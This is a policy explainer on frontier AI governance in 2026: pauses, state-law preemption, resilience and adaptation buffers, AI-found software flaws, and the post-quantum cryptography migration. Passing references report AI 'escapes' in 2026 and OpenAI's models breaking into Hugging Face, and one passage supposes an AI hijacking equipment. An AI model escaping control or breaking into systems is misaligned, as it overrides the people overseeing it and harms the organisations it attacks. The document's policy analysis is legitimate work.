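Other restrictions have ended quickly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, they replaced most of the halt with safety precautions. The US government later relaxed its guidelines as the work proved safer than people had feared. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes.

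One likely reason for the difference is that the biologists and OpenAI could do what was needed to end the restriction, while California's utilities couldn't approve a national waste site. A pause on AI training that lasts until a developer has installed specified monitoring should therefore be easier to end than one that lasts until researchers agree that they have solved alignment. The second condition might still be right if the danger is severe enough, but people who propose it should admit that the pause could last indefinitely.

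### How many lives might delay cost?

Restrictions on a useful technology can kill people. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced much of the lost electricity. Reason's article similarly criticizes US drug regulation, which for years made dying cancer patients wait for permission to try experimental drugs.

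Assessing Andreessen's claim requires estimating AI's risks as well as its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean about 6 million more deaths. With more than 8 billion people alive, the same delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, in expectation, if it cut the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points, or one in 1,300.

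Someone who thinks extinction is possible can easily use this arithmetic to justify a long delay. The earlier example with very large losses has the same problem. But Andreessen can't avoid the comparison by counting only the people AI would save.

The calculation also assumes that delaying frontier AI by a year would delay medical advances by a year. New drugs need clinical trials, which take years even when AI finds the drug quickly. Some of the most useful scientific AI is also fairly small. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped its developers win a Nobel Prize, took a tiny fraction of the computing power in California's threshold, so a rule for frontier models would not have covered it. A delay would lead to more deaths if the next medical advances depend on the most capable general-purpose models.

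### Leaving AI alone can entrench the leaders too

Frontier AI had only a handful of serious competitors before any US state law regulated it. Amodei thinks the technology naturally concentrates economic power, because training and running powerful models takes a lot of computing power. Open-weight models reduce this concentration less than one might hope, since their users still need computers powerful enough to run them.

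Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This isn't a very good comparison, because a kitchen costs far less than a data centre. His other example, the car industry, is a closer match. It is concentrated and heavily regulated, but he thinks regulation isn't the main reason for the concentration.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the status quo as an almost unrestrained race between a few companies, and he expects it to end badly. He believes Amodei is sincere about the risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

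Karpf is particularly doubtful about the proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Bank supervisors can do such work because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He argues that if evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people invested in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

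People with very different politics are suspicious of the leading companies. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) argue from an anti-monopoly position that the request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse. Thompson (2026) distrusts predictions of doom and expects humanity to work things out as it goes. In *Frontier Overhangs*, he says he thinks the concern about safety is genuine, but argues that a slowdown would also ease business problems that rapid progress has created for the leading labs.

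Karpf and Sacks agree that companies should be liable for the harm their products cause, but they disagree about whether the government should do more. Karpf has the stronger argument here. If companies have too much influence over regulation, a government can keep them from designing their own oversight, whereas having no oversight would leave them with more power.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes the dynamist point that a deliberate slowdown gives some group of people the means to steer, and that this is a reason for worry. He thinks this is unavoidable if AI will advance fast enough to threaten human control, so people should work out the best way to do it. He also says that opponents of pacing tend to imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but much slower than he expects. Someone who shares the opponents' expectation has less reason to accept that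 concentration of power.

Some accelerationists may want pacing for their own reasons. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". One argument for pacing is that a modest slowdown that prevented a disaster could also prevent a much harsher political reaction. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, US regulators demanded costly changes to nuclear plants that companies were already building. California's strictest proposals likewise followed the escapes of 2026. The argument holds only if the slowdown reduces accidents and ends when it is supposed to.

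### The ban on state AI laws

The broadest attempt so far to lock AI policy in place came from people who wanted less regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. 404 Media notes that Anthropic opposed it. The Senate first tried to make the ban a condition of federal broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

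Supporters of the ban reasonably argued that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies without many lawyers, and that Congress could still pass a national law at any time. But Congress had no such law ready, and if it had failed to agree on one, most state AI rules would have stayed unenforceable until 2035, probably including the laws that California and New York passed later in 2025. Thierer's doubts about foresight also count against a ten-year ban.

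The Trump administration then tried to achieve much of this without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

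Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. An order to file lawsuits doesn't cancel a law by itself, because a court still has to agree. But the threat of a lawsuit may have some effect. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The new version mainly requires companies to give notice, and Butler's group complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

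Congress is now considering a narrower kind of preemption (federal law overriding state law). In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years rather than ten (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws on frontier AI. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set terms for their own purchases and apply general laws.

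On 19 November Trahan proposed turning this into "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any laws that were more protective. This would suit Postrel's dynamism better than a total ban on state laws or a single national rulebook, because states could keep trying different approaches. Companies would lose some of the simplicity they want from a national standard, and someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

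The 2026 midterm elections improved the chances of a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible, with Democrats due to control both chambers of Congress in January. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, so the new Congress may find it hard to enact a standard that leaves California free to go further.

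## How is resilience supposed to reduce risk?

Resilience is supposed to reduce risk by limiting the damage a dangerous AI capability does once people have it. For example, a hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used. Governments don't have to decide which models to restrict, so they avoid many of the problems with thresholds and entrenchment. But somebody has to pay for the defences and finish them before the attacks begin.

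### Wildavsky's two strategies

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected harms once they appear and learning from them. A passage from the book that marhar (2007) reposted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* gives a ban on certain medical drugs as an example of anticipation, and an inventive drug industry that can respond to new diseases as a source of resilience.

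According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety*, anticipation works only if a government knows what the harm will be, how likely it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. Resilience requires less foresight but more spare resources, such as wealth, knowledge and organisations that can take on a problem nobody planned for.

Wildavsky still wanted some prevention. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the Three Mile Island accident, he warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's ability to respond. He proposed guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came.

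Wildavsky's conditions favour different strategies for different AI risks. Biologists have a fair idea of how someone might attack with a pathogen and know of measures that would make it harder, so anticipation is feasible. Nobody knows as much about how people might lose control of AI. His reasoning favours resilience in that case, but people can't learn from a disaster that leaves no chance of recovery.

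He also thought that safety and danger usually come from the same things. An AEI article argues that this principle should be at the centre of the AI safety debate. Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters in July was a good example of this.

### The steps between a model and a disaster

To explain what resilience to AI would involve, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to a disaster into five steps: development, diffusion (the model's spread to more users), use, initial harm and wider impact. Company safety policies and most AI laws act on development and diffusion. Adaptation takes those two steps as given and acts on the later ones, much as a country might build flood defences as well as cutting its carbon emissions.

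Adaptation can take three forms. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly. Defence keeps that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can help a novice make a known virus | Remove dangerous virology from the model's knowledge |
| Diffusion | Anyone can download a similar model | Delay the open release |
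| Use | An attacker plans a release and orders DNA | *Avoidance:* screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials |
| Initial harm | The virus infects people and starts to spread | *Defence:* filter indoor air and detect the first cases early |
| Impact | The outbreak becomes a pandemic | *Remedy:* produce vaccines quickly and hand out stockpiled masks |

Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and checking who is buying. Screening is useful because an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

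The defences can reduce risk much more together than any of them does alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that screening stops 80% of attempted attacks, early detection contains half of the outbreaks that still occur, and vaccines and masks prevent 70% of the deaths from the outbreaks that aren't contained. Together they would reduce expected deaths by 97%.

This assumes that the defences fail independently. An attacker skilled enough to get around screening might also choose a pathogen that tests miss and vaccines don't stop. If every attack that got past screening also defeated the other defences, expected deaths would fall by only 80%. If AI also made attempts ten times as common, expected deaths would be twice their original level, despite the defences.

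Defences therefore need regular updates. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. For DNA screening, a government could ask trusted experts to try to order dangerous sequences, fix whatever let the orders through, and repeat the test as models improve. Much of this is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, because it prepares for an attack people can already foresee.

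Road safety is a popular precedent for resilience. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But deaths had risen for decades before the decline, and governments also forced carmakers to change their cars. The example therefore supports combining adaptation with rules on the technology more than relying on adaptation alone.

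### How much time can restrictions buy?

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside restrictions, partly because restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million or more on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company, Mosaic, claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. They explain why in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson (not the Thompson who wrote *Frontier Overhangs*). Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary if it acts before harm has appeared, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of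 these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

Their main argument is that nonproliferation, a policy of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, can delay that spread by only a few months. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones, then tighten the rules as training got cheaper. Nuclear nonproliferation was also very expensive, but inspectors could concentrate on enriched uranium, a kind of physical bottleneck that AI lacks.

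Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen the places where attacks do damage. They suggest AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of DNA orders. They note that automated tools have been finding software flaws for years on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to the systems they test.

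This history is encouraging, but the older tools find flaws and leave most of the attack to a person. OpenAI's models did much more than find flaws when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the events of 2026 are a better test of whether defenders benefit.

A few months can also help if defenders use them well. A software company can often fix a serious flaw in days, so a short delay might let it protect most of its customers. The same delay does little for a hospital whose old equipment can't take the update. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point, since they think testing before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well.

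### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner builds her strategy around this extra time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During that period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

The gap closes because the cost of matching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, even while the cost of building the best model rises. Suppose a capability initially costs $1 billion to reach, and that cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be about $12 million, and a rule meant to keep the capability from terrorists would have to cover every organisation with that much to spend.

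Toner thinks a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate is shorter because they count capable models that people can reach over the internet. An attacker doesn't need to own the computer, so the shorter estimate is probably safer to plan around.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases. Better forecasts also help, because defenders can start work before the capability exists. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and the capability spreads nine months after it first appears. Defenders who start when it appears will finish three months late, but either a three-month delay in open release or a forecast three months ahead would give them enough time.

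In 2025, Toner thought AI was already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that the buffer for that danger had begun. She suggested investing in vaccines that work against many strains, monitoring for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, though she stressed that she isn't a biosecurity expert. If she was right about the timing, governments have already used up well over a year of that buffer.

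She doesn't promise that the strategy will work. A new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, and she leaves out loss of control, where she has much less confidence in adaptation.

Her disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is often smaller than it sounds. When she presses them, many turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two, which would also lengthen the buffer.

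### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technology in particular. He first made the case in a 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin (2025) explains in *d/acc* that the name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means favouring inventions that protect people over those that help attackers. He wants defences that don't depend on a central authority, because the people in charge may themselves be dangerous.

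Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out within two months. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is present. About 60% of people then wear masks or stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to stop the spread.

The figure is fictional, but the mechanism is sound. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the usual number is three and filtered air cuts it to 1.5, people's own precautions need to prevent just over a third of the remaining infections.

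The objection Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that if powerful AI is only a few years away, nobody will finish all these defences in time, so governments also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He replied that he would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes.

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that needed weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would apply to every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own military. Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause stopgaps, and wants to use the time they provide to build defences.

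This proposal goes well beyond what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for, though they also wanted the option of a slowdown. A leading advocate of defensive technology designed it, and it is one of the most drastic pauses anyone has proposed. But it would also take computing power away from defenders using AI to repair software or develop vaccines, and its all-or-nothing approval would make them hard to exempt.

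### Who should do the work?

Advocates of resilience give the largest share of the work to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to fund defences, coordinate agencies, run early-warning systems and get information to local institutions quickly. Bernardi and colleagues also want AI companies to release models in stages and give defenders access to their best systems. In cybersecurity, this could help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good models.

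Companies that put AI into other people's offices and infrastructure also affect how well society can cope with AI agents, even if they never train a frontier model. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 indicators of this effect. Some measure how much a company adds to the danger, for instance by giving its agents more autonomy. Others cover whether customers can quickly stop an agent that misbehaves, whether the company repairs the harm, and whether it reports incidents publicly.

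Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was best where resilience also helped sell products, such as security software and tools for identifying agents. It was weaker for commitments that could cost the company money, such as shutting systems down in an emergency or compensating people for harm.

Risk thresholds came up in 25 relevant passages, more than any other indicator, but firm red lines were among the weak spots. A company can evidently write a lot about limits without committing to many. The study covers only what Microsoft chose to publish, so it can't show how safe the company's practices are.

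Simons and colleagues also warn that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in publicity and in arguments against regulation. If a company releases a risky product and tells schools to become more resilient, it leaves the schools with much of the work of making that product safe.

### Why resilience gets too little money

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, makes resilience one of its four main areas. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Simons and colleagues cite, argues that organisations underinvest in resilience because whoever builds a defence bears the cost while the benefits spread widely.

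Suppose better security would cost a hospital $1 million and save it $600,000 in expected losses. It would also save patients, insurers and connected hospitals $2 million. Society would gain $1.6 million overall, but the hospital would lose $400,000, so it has a good reason not to buy it. The benefits are also hard to see because people don't notice the outbreaks that security prevents.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political explanation. Resilience requires many agencies and legislators to work together, which the US government does badly, whereas the president can restrict AI companies with far less help. Restrictions are also satisfying because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk.

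This explanation weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. A government that can't manage ordinary policymaking probably won't build good defences in the few months before a capability spreads. They would fix policymaking anyway, since future technologies will need it too, but that would be slow, and the defences are needed soon.

Buterin suggests changing the incentives by making owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The hospital would then have to consider the harm to everyone else. But liability could ruin schools and small hospitals, which are among the institutions least able to defend themselves. Public funding would be fairer to them, although Buterin warns that when the public votes on which projects to fund, the money tends to go to visible products and not to the obscure software those products depend on.

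Governments may be more willing to pay for resilience if they think it will help them compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that countries should try to maximise AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He finds that the US, Chinese and EU strategies all mention managing AI risk, but none treats it as a source of national advantage.

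In Jackson's illustration, the country that develops advanced AI first starts collecting the benefits earlier, but a slower rival eventually overtakes it because better resilience makes the rival's costs 5% lower. The more damaging AI is, the sooner this happens. Suppose AI yields 100 a year in benefits and the rival starts two years late. If the leader's costs are 90 a year, the rival catches up in total net benefits about six and a half years after the leader started. If they are 50, it takes 42 years. A government that expects the costs of AI accidents to be fairly low would therefore have little competitive reason to invest in resilience.

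## Did defenders keep up with AI in cybersecurity and cryptography?

Defenders partly kept up in 2026. In software, AI found serious flaws much faster than people could fix them, though some large organisations got a few months' head start. In cryptography, engineers already had replacements for the methods that AI weakened, because they had spent years preparing for a different threat. In both cases AI companies held something back while others worked on the defences, so the year wasn't a test of how well defenders could keep up without restrictions on AI.

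### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give early access to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

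Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks. Its skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, so a developer can't avoid this danger just by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

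Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with holding the model back. Anthropic reasoned that the software industry needed time to prepare, so the restriction amounts to a deliberate attempt to create an adaptation buffer.

Defenders found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

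### Fixing took longer than finding

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found still needed attention. The model had found them within about a month, so the backlog was not as bad as it sounds. But by late May, Anthropic thought that progress on software security was limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than by finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a gradual shift in the company's support towards those later steps.

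A software flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it is real and privately tells the maintainer, the maintainer writes a fix that doesn't break anything else, and every user installs it. AI has helped most with finding flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI still isn't as good at creating patches as it is at exploiting flaws.

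The head start over other leading developers was short, as OpenAI had a comparable model within five months of Anthropic's announcement. In July, little more than three months after the announcement, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By 1 September, OpenAI had said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also restrict access at first, limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

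Suppose maintainers could fix 200 serious flaws a week. They would need 50 weeks to fix 10,000, and would have fixed only about 4,200 in the 21 weeks between Anthropic's announcement and OpenAI's. They could remove much of the danger by fixing the most damaging flaws first. But attackers with a similar model might find different flaws, so fixing all 10,000 wouldn't make the software safe.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this strategy, because nobody can limit them to trusted testers. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Geo News, cites estimates that Chinese AI models, which include the best open-weight ones, are only 90 days behind American models. With that lag, an equivalent of Mythos Preview could have been available by early July. That date is only a rough guide, since a model that trails by 90 days on average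 can trail by much more or less at hacking.

In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signers were particularly worried about hospitals and water treatment plants. Some signers sell security products and so benefit from alarm, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no such commercial interest, gave a similar warning in November. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

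Early access also went mainly to defenders who were already strong, and Project Glasswing's 50 or so partners were a tiny fraction of the organisations at risk. Apple and Microsoft can send a fix to hundreds of millions of devices overnight. A small hospital that uses their products benefits from those fixes, but it still has to look after its own older systems.

### Did hurried repairs cause the November outages?

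A run of technology failures in November 2026 led many people to suspect AI was involved. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collected the explanations.

| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
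| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance", according to the agency |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI had not caused its outage.

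Only the NSA's failure had a reported link to flaws found with AI's help. In October, the US government had issued an alert about these flaws, which were in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, failed to restart after technicians installed the fixes. His account and the agency's could both be true, because technicians often install fixes during scheduled maintenance. The fixes also caused some smaller outages and delays elsewhere.

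So the evidence that haste caused the November outages is thin, but haste clearly has a drawback, because it cuts into the time organisations normally spend testing a fix before they install it. Yet they also have a reason to hurry, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report that attackers now use AI to study new patches and work out which flaws they repair. Each patch can therefore put anyone who is slow to install it in more danger.

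How long organisations should test a fix depends on how fast attackers move. Suppose an untested fix has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $1 million, and a week of testing cuts the chance to 0.5%. The testing saves $15,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, the week's delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.15 percentage points to the chance of an attack. As attackers get faster, more organisations should skip the wait, and some extra outages may be worth accepting.

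### The replacements for weakened cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. It also lets a software company sign an update so that a device can check where it came from. Both uses depend on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for an attacker to solve.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been present in the mathematics, so people have to switch to different cryptographic methods because fixing software bugs won't remove them.

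Those methods already existed. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist retired from Columbia University, recounts their history in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In 2005 the NSA urged people to move from the older RSA method to elliptic-curve cryptography. Ten years later it told those who hadn't yet switched not to spend much on switching, because it now worried that future quantum computers would break both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then ran an open process to develop post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such computers, and published the first finished standards in 2024.

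The new standards rely on different mathematics, so the weaknesses that AI found don't affect them. This was partly luck, because governments had practised what Wildavsky called anticipation by preparing for quantum computers, and those preparations also worked against a danger they hadn't expected.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had anticipated this in July. Anthropic had just published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack on a proposed post-quantum signature method and a more limited result about a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, Green wrote that with a historic change of algorithms already under way, there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis".

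His argument only works if the replacements can withstand attack. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Bellovin thinks it has little immediate practical relevance, since an attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". NIST (2026) assessed the work and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. But attacks on cryptography tend to improve. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should be able to change algorithms easily and shouldn't rely on any single one.

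### How long will the switch take?

Officials responded by speeding up their planned migration to post-quantum cryptography. On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that NSA guidance suggested stronger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. Eight large technology companies backed the faster timetable in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

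| Who has to switch | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| The US government's most important systems | 2030 for agreeing keys, 2031 for signatures |
| All other US agency systems | 2035 |

The American dates come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June, before the disclosures. The NSA's standard also sets a deadline of 1 January 2027 for US national security systems. Britain kept its timetable. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, as saying of the deadlines, "These aren't optional."

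Ordinary internet users will mostly switch to post-quantum encryption without noticing. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get the rest of the protection without any action from users. But the traffic figure overstates progress, because a few popular websites and browsers account for much of the traffic. A hospital scanner sends very little data over the internet and may run for fifteen years on software that nobody can update. The NSA warned that organisations which keep buying equipment without the new protections may later have to replace it.

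Hospitals and banks could easily need most of a decade to switch. An earlier switch, away from a function called SHA-1 that helped websites prove their identity, took even longer. Chinese researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than people had thought, but the main web browsers didn't stop accepting it for that purpose until 2017, even though browsers are some of the easiest software to update. The American dates also don't by themselves bind a private hospital or bank, because an executive order mainly directs federal agencies.

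A fast migration is already too late for some data, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a method. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration takes, and *z* is the number of years until attackers can break the old encryption.

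A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and takes eight years to migrate to new encryption needs its old encryption to last 28 years. Halving the migration time only reduces that to 24. Migrating sooner protects records sent after the switch, but not those someone has already copied. Bellovin points out that this matters much more to the NSA, which wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, than to someone whose shopping history might leak.

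### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name the weakened algorithms or publish their methods. This makes an attack harder to copy, but probably not for long. If two companies each found weaknesses separately, a third with a similar model probably can too. Chinese developers may be only months behind, while many of the official deadlines are at least four years away. The danger in the meantime depends on how hard the attacks are to carry out. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to manage them and thought the problem would remain "the domain of national security".

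Secrecy also made it harder for defenders to know what to do first. As a compromise, the NSA listed several methods that operators of sensitive networks should remove, without saying whether any had become weaker. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is a wasteful way to carry out a major upgrade, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

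He seems right that some of the confusion was avoidable. Officials could probably have let more independent experts examine the findings and vouch for the advice without publishing a method of attack.

### Who decided to hold back?

In both cases a temporary restriction gave defenders time. Anthropic withheld a model in April, and by December it and OpenAI were withholding mathematical results. No law on frontier AI required either step, and neither followed automatically from an if-then commitment. The companies judged that holding back was wise, and in April Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and could wait.

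The cryptography case was less voluntary than the companies' statement suggests. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

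The research pause is harder to defend than the decision to keep particular attacks secret. Cryptographers come to trust a method after many people have tried and failed to break it, as Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out. Stopping that work at the leading American companies reduces testing of the new standards just as organizations are hurrying to adopt them. Soghoian, who told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", expects foreign companies to do the research anyway. The NSA could reply that even a few months' delay helps, but it would have to show that defenders gain more from the delay than they lose from reduced testing.

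### Would this work for biology?

A similar approach to biological weapons would need a much longer restriction. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. Even at that unusual speed, a five-month head start like Project Glasswing's would have ended long before the first ordinary patient got a dose. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them, whereas a software company can copy a patch for almost nothing.

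A company would also have to recognise the danger in time. Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack on a cryptographic method is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the method. Anthropic found that tests of biological risk are much less conclusive, so a developer might hold back too late, or for a year without needing to.

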